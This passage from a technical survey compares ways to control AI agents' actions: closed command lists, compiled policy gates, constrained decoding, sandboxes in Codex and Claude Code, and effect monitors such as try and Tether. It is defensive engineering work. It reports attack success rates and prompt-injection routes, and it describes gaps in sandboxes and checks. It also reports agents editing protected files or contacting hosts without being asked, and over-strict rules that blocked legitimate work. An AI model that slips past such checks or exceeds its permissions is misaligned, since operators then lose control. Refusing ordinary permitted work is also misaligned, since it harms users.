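The theorem doesn't guarantee that the policy is good or that allowed actions are harmless. If the model sets valve 2 to 90 percent when the user meant valve 1, the gate lets the command through. Bhattarai and Vu state this limit and distinguish authorization security (no forbidden action runs) from overall safety.

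They also argue that persuasive text cannot influence σ, because σ is outside the model. This is true of the function itself, but such text can influence its inputs, because the model chooses the parameters and parts of the context may come from documents that an attacker wrote.

### Counting the commands

A finite list is useful mainly because an engineer can test all of it. If each of four valves has 101 settings, there are 4 × 101 = 404 commands, and testing them all at one per second takes less than seven minutes.

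If each command also carries a note of exactly twenty lower-case letters, the note alone can have 26^20 values, or about 2 × 10^28. Testing them all at a billion per second would take more than 600 billion years. There is still only one action type, so we can infer little about the number of commands from the fact that A is finite.

The size of this number isn't a danger in itself. If the control unit only stores the note and no program ever parses it, every note has the same effect on the valves, and an engineer can establish this by reading a few lines of code. The difficulty starts when some component gives the text a meaning, because the field then accepts a whole language, as Poll warned about strings in general. Several common parameters do this:

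| Parameter | What interprets it | A narrower replacement |
|---|---|---|
| File path | The operating system, which follows links and treats two dots as the parent folder | The number of a file in a list that the application made |
| Email or web address | A mail server that may forward the message, or a website that may redirect the request | An entry in a list of approved contacts or sites |
| Search query | The search engine, which may have its own operators | A fixed query with typed gaps |
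| Message body | The reader, who may be another AI agent | A template with typed gaps |
| Note in the agent's memory | The model, when it reads the note later | Fixed fields with permitted values |

Bhattarai and Vu's example, a research assistant, has only six action types, but three of them take free text: searching for documents, writing to memory and sending email.

Bhattarai and Vu deal with email bodies by checking where the content came from. Data carries labels such as "untrusted" or "confidential", and the gate blocks confidential content unless a separate action has released it. The gate doesn't have to interpret the message. However, if a model reads a confidential file and then writes a summary, nobody can reliably tell which sentences draw on that file, so a cautious system has to label the whole summary confidential. Bhattarai and Vu accept that this will block some harmless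 messages, and they don't claim to clean free text perfectly.

### What the adapter decides

A closed list can make the executor look simpler than it is, because the adapter takes over much of the interpretation. Suppose the plant's valves respond to an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamps, a common industrial standard. For `SET 3 040`, the adapter has to know which wire leads to valve 3 and convert 40 percent into a current:

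`4 + 0.40 × 16 = 10.4 milliamps`

If valve 3 is fully open at 4 milliamps and closed at 20, this current opens it to 60 percent, although the gate approved 40. The theorem still holds because its conditions concern σ and not the adapter, but the checker and the executor have derived different actions from the same command.

Such an adapter can still be part of a dumb actuator, because its developer chose the wire and the formula beforehand and an engineer can test all 404 results. An adapter that makes decisions while it runs is different. To send a message to "Ana", it may have to look her up in a directory, and the result depends on what the directory contains at that moment. The application can extend the parse-once design from syntax to names by looking up the address before the check, so that σ and the mail server receive the same address.

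An adapter that pastes approved parameters into a shell line or an SQL query brings back the parsing problems that argument vectors and parameterised queries avoid.

Bhattarai and Vu count adapters among the components that everyone has to trust, and recommend running them in strict sandboxes. Adapters can require a lot of code. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) had to build 60 typed tools for a simulated software company with four online services, and somebody would have to maintain each one as the services changed.

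### When a model supplies the facts

A checker can enforce a limit on valve 3 using only the numbers in the command. Many other rules, such as "send nothing to an address that came from an untrusted email", depend on context. To apply this rule, the checker has to determine where the address came from, which may require reading text.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, divide this job in two. Before each tool call, their system fills in a set of records, each with a small number of possible values. It computes some directly, such as whether the user still has to approve an earlier step. For others, such as the origin of a parameter, a language model reads the context and picks one of the predefined values. A fixed policy then decides from the records alone:

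`verdict = V(α(task, history, call))`

Here α produces the records and V is the policy. Because the records have finitely many possible values, software can check V thoroughly before deployment. Zhang and colleagues use Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula, to look for a combination of records for which the policy's verdict would violate a safety requirement. They revise the policy if Z3 finds one, and deploy it only once Z3 has shown that none exists.

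This proof covers V but not the model's part in α. If the model wrongly records that an address came from the user, the policy will correctly evaluate a false record. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this step relies on the model's understanding of language but argue that choosing among a few values leaves less room for error than judging a whole action.

Their results support this, at least on familiar tasks. They tested ActGov on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer tasks in which agents often have to take instructions from outside sources. For the model DeepSeek-v4-pro, the results were:

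| Policy | AgentDyn, tasks completed without attack | AgentDyn, successful attacks | AgentDojo, tasks completed without attack | AgentDojo, successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 8.6% | 87.8% | 6.1% |
| Built for the same benchmark | 60.0% | 0.7% | 75.5% | 0.0% |
| Built for the other benchmark | 10.0% | 0.0% | 22.4% | 0.0% |

On AgentDyn, task completion fell by at most 3.4 points for the other three models tested. The last row shows how much the policy depends on having seen similar work. On unfamiliar tasks it refused so much that the agent became almost useless, so the zero for attacks means little there.

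GPT-5.5 drafted the policies in the table over ten rounds, and people reviewed them. When DeepSeek-v4-pro wrote a policy for AgentDyn without human review and with half the training data, the agent completed 53.3 percent of the tasks. With policies from two other models, it completed only about 30 percent.

### Rules that block their own conditions

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a model only before deployment, to translate a company's written policy into rules. Each rule combines a condition from a fixed vocabulary with the tools it applies to. While the agent works, a gate without any model evaluates these rules in microseconds. The gate takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the agent's claims.

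Such a gate enforces every translation error exactly. Yu and colleagues found several rules that looked reasonable but could not work:

| Written policy | What the compiled rule did | How they caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticate the user at the start of the conversation | Blocked every tool until then, including the two lookup tools that authenticate users | A check for rules that block the tools needed to satisfy them |
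| Get the user's confirmation before changing a booking | Also required confirmation for eight tools that only read data | A check that confirmation rules cover only tools that change data |
| Check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment | Forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time they are legitimate | A replay of old conversations, in which the rule refused 47 of 49 requests from successful runs |

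With the first rule in force, no customer could have got anything done. The repair exempts the two lookup tools.

These errors were common. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 29 of 79 candidate rules for an airline and 7 of 53 for a shop. In a separate experiment without the checks, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 shop rules could not function. Errors still occurred when a stronger model translated the policy, and one of its rules would have refused every call to any of the 14 airline tools.

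Yu and colleagues tested the repaired rules on τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, and measured violations with a separate set of hand-written rules. The share of data-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 percent for the airline agent and from 30.8 to 6.9 percent for the shop agent. The airline agent made only a third as many changes as before but completed slightly more tasks, because many of the blocked changes would have ruined the result. The shop agent completed about as many tasks as before.

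The automatic checks can show that a rule can work, but not that it matches the policy's meaning. One part of the airline's policy prohibits changes to basic economy flights, but another part allows these passengers to change cabin. The compiled rule refused both flight and cabin changes. The hand-written rule that Yu and colleagues used for comparison did too, so people had misread the policy in the same way.

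Some rules can't separate good actions from bad ones even when they work as intended. On AgentDojo, Yu and colleagues wrote policies that mostly allowed actions only on targets the user had named, such as a recipient or a channel. These policies cut the attack success rate to between 0 and 3.6 percent, but they also blocked legitimate work. The share of harmless tasks the agent completed fell by 5 percentage points in the travel section and by 76.2 points in the Slack section, from 90.5 to 14.3 percent. Slack tasks often require an agent to open a link or write to a channel that it found in somebody's message. Attackers plant instructions for the same kind of action, so a rule based on who named the target can't block one and allow the other.

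The system in *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) also guides the agent, because an agent that learns only that a call is forbidden may keep repeating it. The system translates a manual into formal rules about the order of steps and, when it blocks a call, tells the agent which step to take first. In one set of banking tasks, the share that a Llama 3.1 agent completed correctly in all five attempts rose from 0 to 76 percent. Here too, a model interprets free text for the checker, for instance by deciding whether a reported distance is under 500 km. The translated rules must agree with a set of test cases, but Anand and colleagues describe this agreement as evidence of consistency, not proof.

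Of these designs, NOMOS makes the interpretation easiest to inspect. A mistake in a compiled rule stays the same across calls, and anyone can look for it by reading ten airline rules, whereas a mistake in one of ActGov's records may occur in only one conversation.

### Letting the model write only valid commands

A developer can also restrict the model's output before it reaches the checker. In constrained decoding, which PCC-SQL used to keep forbidden columns out of queries, software rules out some tokens at each step so that the finished text must fit a given grammar. *ChopChop* (2025) defines the method as requiring that, after every token, the text so far can still be completed into a valid string.

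Suppose each token in the valve language is one character and the model has written `SET 3 ` so far. The software permits only 0 or 1 as the next character. If the model writes 1, the software permits only 0 for each of the last two digits, because 100 is the only setting that starts with 1. If the model writes 0, the software permits any two digits after it.

For ordinary tool calls, Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a setting that guarantees that Claude's inputs match the tool's schema. Developers then have no malformed calls to repair by guessing. The checker must still parse and check each call, because the theorem on the command gate requires every action to pass the gate, including any that reach it by another route.

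A valid command can still be the wrong one. `SET 3 040` and `SET 4 040` are equally well formed, so checking the grammar can't reveal that a command names the wrong valve. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five small models on 14 tasks. Without constraints, between 78.6 and 100 percent of their outputs matched the schema, and with constraints all of them did. But in one task that required a web search and an email, the smallest model requested only the search, which was valid because the schema allowed a single call. Another model made both calls, but its email contained only the numbers 1 to 5.

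Larger models make fewer such mistakes, but the distinction still applies to them. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the technique as controlling "form but not content", and warns that strong constraints can also suppress the reasoning that leads to a correct answer. A grammar that contains only SET commands can even force a mistake, because a model that can't identify which valve the user means still has to set one. The list should therefore include commands for asking a question and for doing nothing.

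Developers can build part of the policy into the constraint, such as by allowing only approved recipients. *Only What You've Signed Up For* (Cardei, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) explains that they have to treat each name as a whole. If Alice and Bob are the only permitted recipients and the model writes their names as "Al" + "ice" and "B" + "ob", a filter that approves each piece separately would also allow "Alob". Limits on single parameters have a similar gap, because a forbidden combination of permitted values can still appear. Anand and colleagues restrict each argument separately during generation, so they check the finished call again.

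Cardei and colleagues applied their constraints to diffusion language models, which revise a whole passage repeatedly instead of writing it from left to right. They let an automated attacker try up to 100 variations in each scenario. No attack succeeded when people had checked the policies. When a model had written the policies from the user's request alone, attacks succeeded in about 10 percent of the banking scenarios and in none of the scenarios in the other three sections. The enforcement was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the policies.

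### The case for a closed list

The main advantage of a closed list is that its guarantee doesn't depend on the model. When Yu and colleagues switched their airline agent to Llama 3.3, the new model broke the policy in 86.9 percent of its data-changing calls. The same ten rules reduced that figure to 7.1 percent without any retraining. A better-behaved model would also reduce violations, but the developer would have to retest it after every update.

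A person can also read a short list in full. For the valves, one page can list every action the agent can take, and an engineer can test each one. No checker for a general shell allows a review nearly as complete.

Bhattarai and Vu respond to the objection that such lists are too restrictive. They argue that any useful deployment limits its agent somehow, and that it is better to write the limits down than to hope the model infers them. They add that developers can put any legitimate action on the list, but not unlimited free-form execution.

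### Pressure to add a shell

This reply is convincing only if developers can foresee what the agent will need. Mak and colleagues gave the same two models different sets of tools on two benchmarks of office work. One, TheAgentCompany, simulates a software company, and the other, APEX-Agents, covers banking, consulting and law. The average scores were:

| Tools | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
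|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools only | 44.9% | 45.3% | 41.1% | 39.8% |
| Programs restricted to the typed tools | 52.9% | 45.1% | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Typed tools and a shell | 67.2% | 66.3% | 47.2% | 45.5% |
| Shell only | 69.4% | 67.1% | 48.5% | 44.6% |

On TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 also cost less with the shell, averaging $0.37 per task compared with $1.20 with typed tools. Adding typed tools to the shell did not measurably improve scores.

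TheAgentCompany has no typed tools, so Mak and colleagues had to design the list, and a better one might have narrowed the gap. On APEX-Agents they used the 20 tools that came with the benchmark, and the shell led by only 4.8 to 7.4 points. Still, the shell beat both shell-free options in every comparison, including the option that let the model combine typed tools in a program. The ability to write loops therefore can't explain most of the shell's advantage. The shell also gave the models operations that weren't on the list.

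Developers seem to have reached the same conclusion. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) reports that agents for fixing software have quite different specialised tools, but that these mostly amount to viewing files, editing them and running arbitrary bash commands. In *MCPWorld* (2025), a benchmark for agents that use computers, success rates generally improved when the agent had a bash tool.

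A single entry can defeat the purpose of a closed list. Suppose a developer adds an action type called RUN, with one text parameter that the adapter passes to a shell. The set A is still finite, and the theorem on the command gate still holds, but the action language now contains every shell script, and σ has to assess each one. Bhattarai and Vu rule out such entries in their discussion, but their formal definition does not. A reviewer therefore has to check what each parameter can express as well as the number of action types.

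One way to resist the pressure is to record every job for which the agent lacked a command and add reviewed commands for the most frequent ones. This works where jobs repeat, as in a plant, a bank or an airline's booking system, but works poorly for programming or research, where much of the work is new each time. Mak and colleagues make a similar distinction, recommending the shell where an organisation can isolate whatever the agent runs, and programs restricted to approved tools where security or compliance rules require a fixed list.

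## Machine state, sandboxes and observed effects

Isolation is attractive because parsing a command correctly doesn't fully determine what it will do. Suppose an application starts a program without a shell, using the argument vector `git`, `log`, which lists the changes recorded in a project. The checker and the operating system have the same two strings, so the command has a single reading. Its effect E(a, m) still depends on the machine state m, which includes much more than the project's history.

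### What the state contributes

The operating system may have to search several folders for a program called `git`. Environment variables, the named settings a program receives when it starts, and configuration files can change what the program does. Git's configuration can also name other programs for Git to start, such as one that shows long output a page at a time.

| Part of the state | What it determines | Usual repair |
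|---|---|---|
| Program search path | Which file the system starts | Give the full path of a program that the agent can't replace |
| Environment variables | The program's settings and the libraries it loads | Start with an empty environment and add only what the program needs |
| Configuration files | Defaults, and sometimes further programs to start | Supply a fixed configuration that the agent can't edit |
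| Links | Which file a path leads to | Open the file, then check and use the opened file |
| File contents | What the program processes | Work on a private copy |

Most of these repairs write part of the state into the command. Let r be the value of some setting that affects action a. If the application fixes r itself, for example by giving a full program path, the extended action (a, r) no longer depends on the machine's own value of that setting. The command gets longer, but the checker can now judge the setting's value, which was previously hidden.

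Coding agents mostly send shell commands, so their developers can't settle everything in advance and have to watch for risky changes to the machine's state. Anthropic has Claude Code ask the user before a command changes certain shell variables, including the search path, even if the rest of the command only reads data. Claude Code also asks when a command switches to another folder and then runs git, because git can run scripts that belong to that folder.

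The absence of a file is also part of m. A program may look for a library or a settings file in several places and use the first one it finds, so a new file in an earlier place can change its behaviour. *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try* (Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool called try that can record failed lookups as well as the files a command read.

### Changes after the check

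A path is a poor description of a file because it can be a link to somewhere else. In an example from UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of teaching slides, a path inside the permitted project folder is a link to payroll data outside it. The slides recommend following all links first, as ELBA's file library does. In Claude Code, an allow rule for files applies only if the requested path and the file it leads to both match, while a deny rule applies if either does.

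This gives the right answer at the time of the check. If the machine's state is m₁ during the check but m₂ when the command runs, the checker has approved E(a, m₁) and the machine produces E(a, m₂). Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

The standard fix is to use a handle, a number the operating system returns when a program opens a file. The handle keeps referring to that file even if somebody later renames it or puts another file in its place. If the checker examines the opened file and passes the handle to the executor, both use the same file. Claude Code does something similar when one of its file tools opens an approved file, by confirming that the path still leads to the approved location. A handle doesn't prevent changes to the file's contents, so if the check depends on the contents, the checker needs a copy that nobody else can change.

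Internet names have the same problem, because a name can lead to different addresses at different times. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex looks up a host's address before allowing a connection and blocks the connection if the address isn't public. OpenAI acknowledges that this only reduces the risk, and that a complete fix would require connecting to the same address that Codex checked. That address would then serve as a handle.

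However, many programs accept only file names, and they open other files not named in the command. A developer who can't settle in advance which files a program will use can limit what the program does while it runs.

### Limiting the program instead of reading the command

A sandbox limits what a command can do without parsing it. The operating system starts the program with a restricted set of files and connections and refuses access to anything else. Anthropic explains that the boundary therefore holds "regardless of what the model chose to run". The same limits apply to any programs the command starts.

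Codex and Claude Code use similar mechanisms but different defaults:

| | Codex on the user's machine | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | Yes | No |
| Where commands may write | The workspace, which includes temporary folders | The working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added |
| Network | Off | Only through a proxy, with no hosts allowed at first |
| On macOS | Seatbelt, the system's own sandbox | Seatbelt |
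| On Linux | bubblewrap, a tool that restricts a program's surroundings, and seccomp, a kernel filter | bubblewrap, with an optional seccomp filter |

The proxy in Claude Code runs outside the sandbox and passes on connections to approved hosts. On Linux a sandboxed command has no other route to the network. Most database drivers don't use the proxy, so they can't connect even to an approved host. This is inconvenient, but it blocks a permitted connection rather than allowing a forbidden one.

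Claude Code's sandbox restricts reading much less than writing. By default, a sandboxed command can read almost the whole computer, including files with passwords or access keys. Users can block particular files and have Claude Code remove particular environment variables before each command. Claude Code can also replace an access key with a placeholder, which the proxy exchanges for the real key only in requests to approved hosts. Claude Code has no built-in list of secrets, so these protections cover only the ones the user names.

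A sandbox also has to protect state that later programs will interpret. If a confined command could edit a start-up script or the agent's settings, it could change how programs later run outside the sandbox. Codex therefore makes a project's git data and Codex's own settings folder read-only, even inside a folder where commands may otherwise write. Claude Code also protects its settings, several shell start-up files and the scripts that git runs automatically.

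Claude Code's sandbox confines shell commands, but the built-in file tools follow separate permission rules, and local tool servers run with the user's full access. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default runs commands without it, and when a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may propose running it again outside. Organisations can turn off both behaviours, and should if they rely on the sandbox. UT Austin lists as a common misunderstanding the belief that a newly installed agent is already confined to its project.

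### System calls as an action language

A sandbox still checks commands, but they come from the running program rather than the model. A program can compute in its own memory without the kernel's help. To open a file, start another program or connect to a network, it makes a system call, a numbered request to the kernel. System calls are thus also an action language, and the kernel usually both checks and executes them.

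This language is much smaller than the shell's. Linux has a few hundred system calls, each with a number and no more than six arguments. Any shell finishes its expansions before the kernel receives a call, so a checker at this level doesn't need to know bash's rules. When `mv *.png Screenshots` moves nineteen pictures within one disk, the kernel typically receives nineteen requests to rename a file, each with the old name and the new one.

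The kernel still has to interpret system calls. A path is relative to the current folder and may pass through links, and a rename can replace an existing file, so the effect of a call still depends on the machine's state. But system calls make a single reading easier, because the kernel can look up the file, check permission for that file and then act on it, much as PostgreSQL does with tables. If a monitor outside the kernel also follows the path, it produces a second reading, which may be out of date by the time the kernel acts.

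The kernel is a poor reference monitor by Anderson's standard, since Linux has tens of millions of lines of code. Policies are also limited to the distinctions the operating system makes. While designing a Windows sandbox, OpenAI considered giving the workspace a "low integrity" label so that Codex could write there while running with few rights. OpenAI rejected the idea because the label would have let every other low-integrity program on the machine write to the user's files there too.

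System calls are also too detailed to show what a command is for. Listing the top folder of a disk can take hundreds of them. A network call contains a numeric address, without the name of the site or the content of the request. To apply a policy such as "don't upload confidential files", something has to translate these calls back into actions that people recognise.

### Running a command on a disposable copy

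One way to learn what a command will do is to run it where its changes can still be discarded. Try does this with an overlay, a Linux feature that places an empty, writable layer on top of the existing files. The program finds every file in its usual place, but the upper layer stores any changed files and records any deletions, so the originals stay as they were. Afterwards the user can review the changes and apply all, some or none of them.

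Lamprou and colleagues illustrate this with a clean-up script that a language model might write. If a user starts it from certain places, it fails in the same way as the Steam updater and deletes far more than the contents of its own folder. If the user runs the script under try, they get a list of changes that begins with the deletion of the machine's main folders, and they can discard those changes.

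A record of observed effects can also be more complete than a program's own preview. Lamprou and colleagues compared try with the preview modes built into five commands. In preview mode, the copying program rsync left some effects out of its log file, while try reported them all. However, try was much slower, averaging 0.26 seconds compared with 0.03, because it does the real work and then discards it. Running five scripts written by a language model through try took 1.1 to 1.9 times as long as running them directly.

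Lamprou and colleagues designed `try` to guard against everyday mistakes, and say it isn't meant to contain a program that deliberately evades it. Its overlay mainly covers files. It can block network access, but it can't undo a request that has already reached another machine.

### Judging the effects with Tether

Tether, published in November 2026, builds on try and replaces the person who looks through the changes with a policy:

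1. Tether runs the proposed command in an overlay and records its system calls. A local proxy holds each outgoing network request.
2. It translates the record into a sequence of abstract actions. There are eleven kinds: read, write, create, delete, copy, concatenate, send, receive, upload, download and gain higher privileges.
3. A monitor compares each abstract action with the policy.
4. If the policy allows them all, Tether applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise it discards them.

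After approving a command, Tether applies the changes from the first run instead of running the command again, so the machine gets the same effects that Tether checked. This closes much of the gap between check and use, although another program might have changed the original files in the meantime.

The policy's decisions depend on state, which Tether represents by labels. Every file has one, such as Public or Sensitive, and Tether updates the labels after each allowed action. In the example of the status report that an agent uploads twice, the policy allows uploads only of Public files:

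| Command | Abstract action | Report's label before | Decision | Report's label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | upload(report, site) | Public | Allow | Public |
| Copy the inventory into the report | copy(inventory, report) | Public | Allow | Sensitive |
| Upload the report again | upload(report, site) | Sensitive | Refuse | Sensitive |

The two uploads differ only in m, and the label records the one fact about m that this rule uses. If the agent first copies the inventory through several temporary files, each copy keeps the label.

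Tether keeps a label for the agent too. If a command displays a Sensitive file, the text enters the model's context, and the agent's label rises to at least Sensitive. Whatever the agent writes afterwards may draw on that text, so a file it writes to gets the combined label:

`label(file) := max(label(file), label(agent))`

System calls don't show which bytes went where, so if a script reads one file and later writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first. This avoids missing a flow but causes false alarms. For instance, a text search through the whole disk opens every file, including secret ones, and Tether may then block the agent's next steps even if nothing secret appeared in the results.

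Sistla and colleagues measured false alarms by replaying harmless work from two benchmarks for coding agents. Tether blocked 5 of 218 runs on MonitoringBenchHonest (2.3 percent) and 69 of 1,372 on LinuxArena (5.0 percent), or 4.7 percent overall. In 50 of the 74 blocked runs, the agent had edited a protected file without being asked to, and in another 7 it had contacted a host that the task didn't mention. Sistla and colleagues consider those refusals correct, and suggest that Tether could ask the user instead of blocking the action. The other 17 came from reading secret or sensitive files, and most of them are false alarms that adjusting the policy won't remove.

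These rates probably make the system look slightly better than it is. They cover only runs in which Tether could trace and model every action, and the policy's designers had refined its rules by testing them on benchmark runs. A company with different work is likely to see more false alarms at first. Tether also doesn't cover effects outside the system it traces, such as what a database does with a query or what a process does after the command has ended. A cautious policy can refuse such commands, but this also blocks more ordinary work.

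Sistla and colleagues used the proof assistant Lean to prove seven properties of Tether's 24-rule policy, including that secret data never reaches the agent's context. Those proofs cover sequences of abstract actions. The researchers only tested the translation from system calls to abstract actions, by generating file operations with a known result and comparing Tether's translation with it. Most of the interpretation in Tether happens in this translator, though it at least works the same way every time, like NOMOS's compiled rules.

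### What isolation leaves undecided

For some jobs, the choice of action language hardly matters if the model's commands run in a sandbox. The cloud version of Codex, for example, works in a separate container, normally without network access, and OpenAI removes the secrets used for setup before the agent starts. The worst likely result is a bad proposal that somebody rejects. A parsing mistake by a checker would do little harm there, so there is little reason to give up the shell's flexibility.

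Most agents need to affect something their users care about, so the sandbox has to include it. Permission to write in a project folder allows both a correct repair and the deletion of half the code. A sandbox that let Cowork reorganise a family's files would also have let it delete their photographs. The kernel has no information about what the user wanted. Logs at this level are limited in the same way. OpenAI observes that they mostly record what happened, and security staff have to work out why. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2 and 22.1 percent of runs on their two benchmarks can't be judged without examining the content, for example to tell whether a change to a permitted file is malicious.

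Holding changes back for review helps with this, because a person who knows what they asked for can compare it with what the command did. The list of changes would have included the deleted photographs. But a single command can change thousands of files, and Lamprou and colleagues found the lists so long that they added a module in which a language model summarises them, which leaves the user relying on another model's interpretation.

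Some effects can't be held back for a review at the end. A program that sends a request usually needs the answer before it can continue, so Tether has to allow or refuse each request when it arrives, based on the actions so far. If it refuses a later action, it can discard the file changes but can't recall a request it has already forwarded. Emails, payments and valve commands can't be recalled either. Running `SET 3 040` on a copy of the file system wouldn't show its effect, since the valve isn't in the file system. An operator can set the valve back afterwards, but that doesn't return the water that has already gone through. A checker therefore has to judge such commands before they run, which is only practical if their effects are easy to predict.

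The action language also affects how tightly a sandbox can restrict access. In one Claude Code mode, the model lists the hosts each command needs. A classifier reviews the list together with the command, and approval gives that command alone access to those hosts while it runs. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes Codex's newer permission profiles, which combine file and network rules in a named policy so that an administrator can prepare different boundaries for different work. With a closed list of commands, a developer can restrict access further by giving each adapter only what its command requires. The adapter for SET, for example, needs a connection to one control unit. A sandbox for arbitrary shell lines must allow all the access needed for the agent's most demanding legitimate job.
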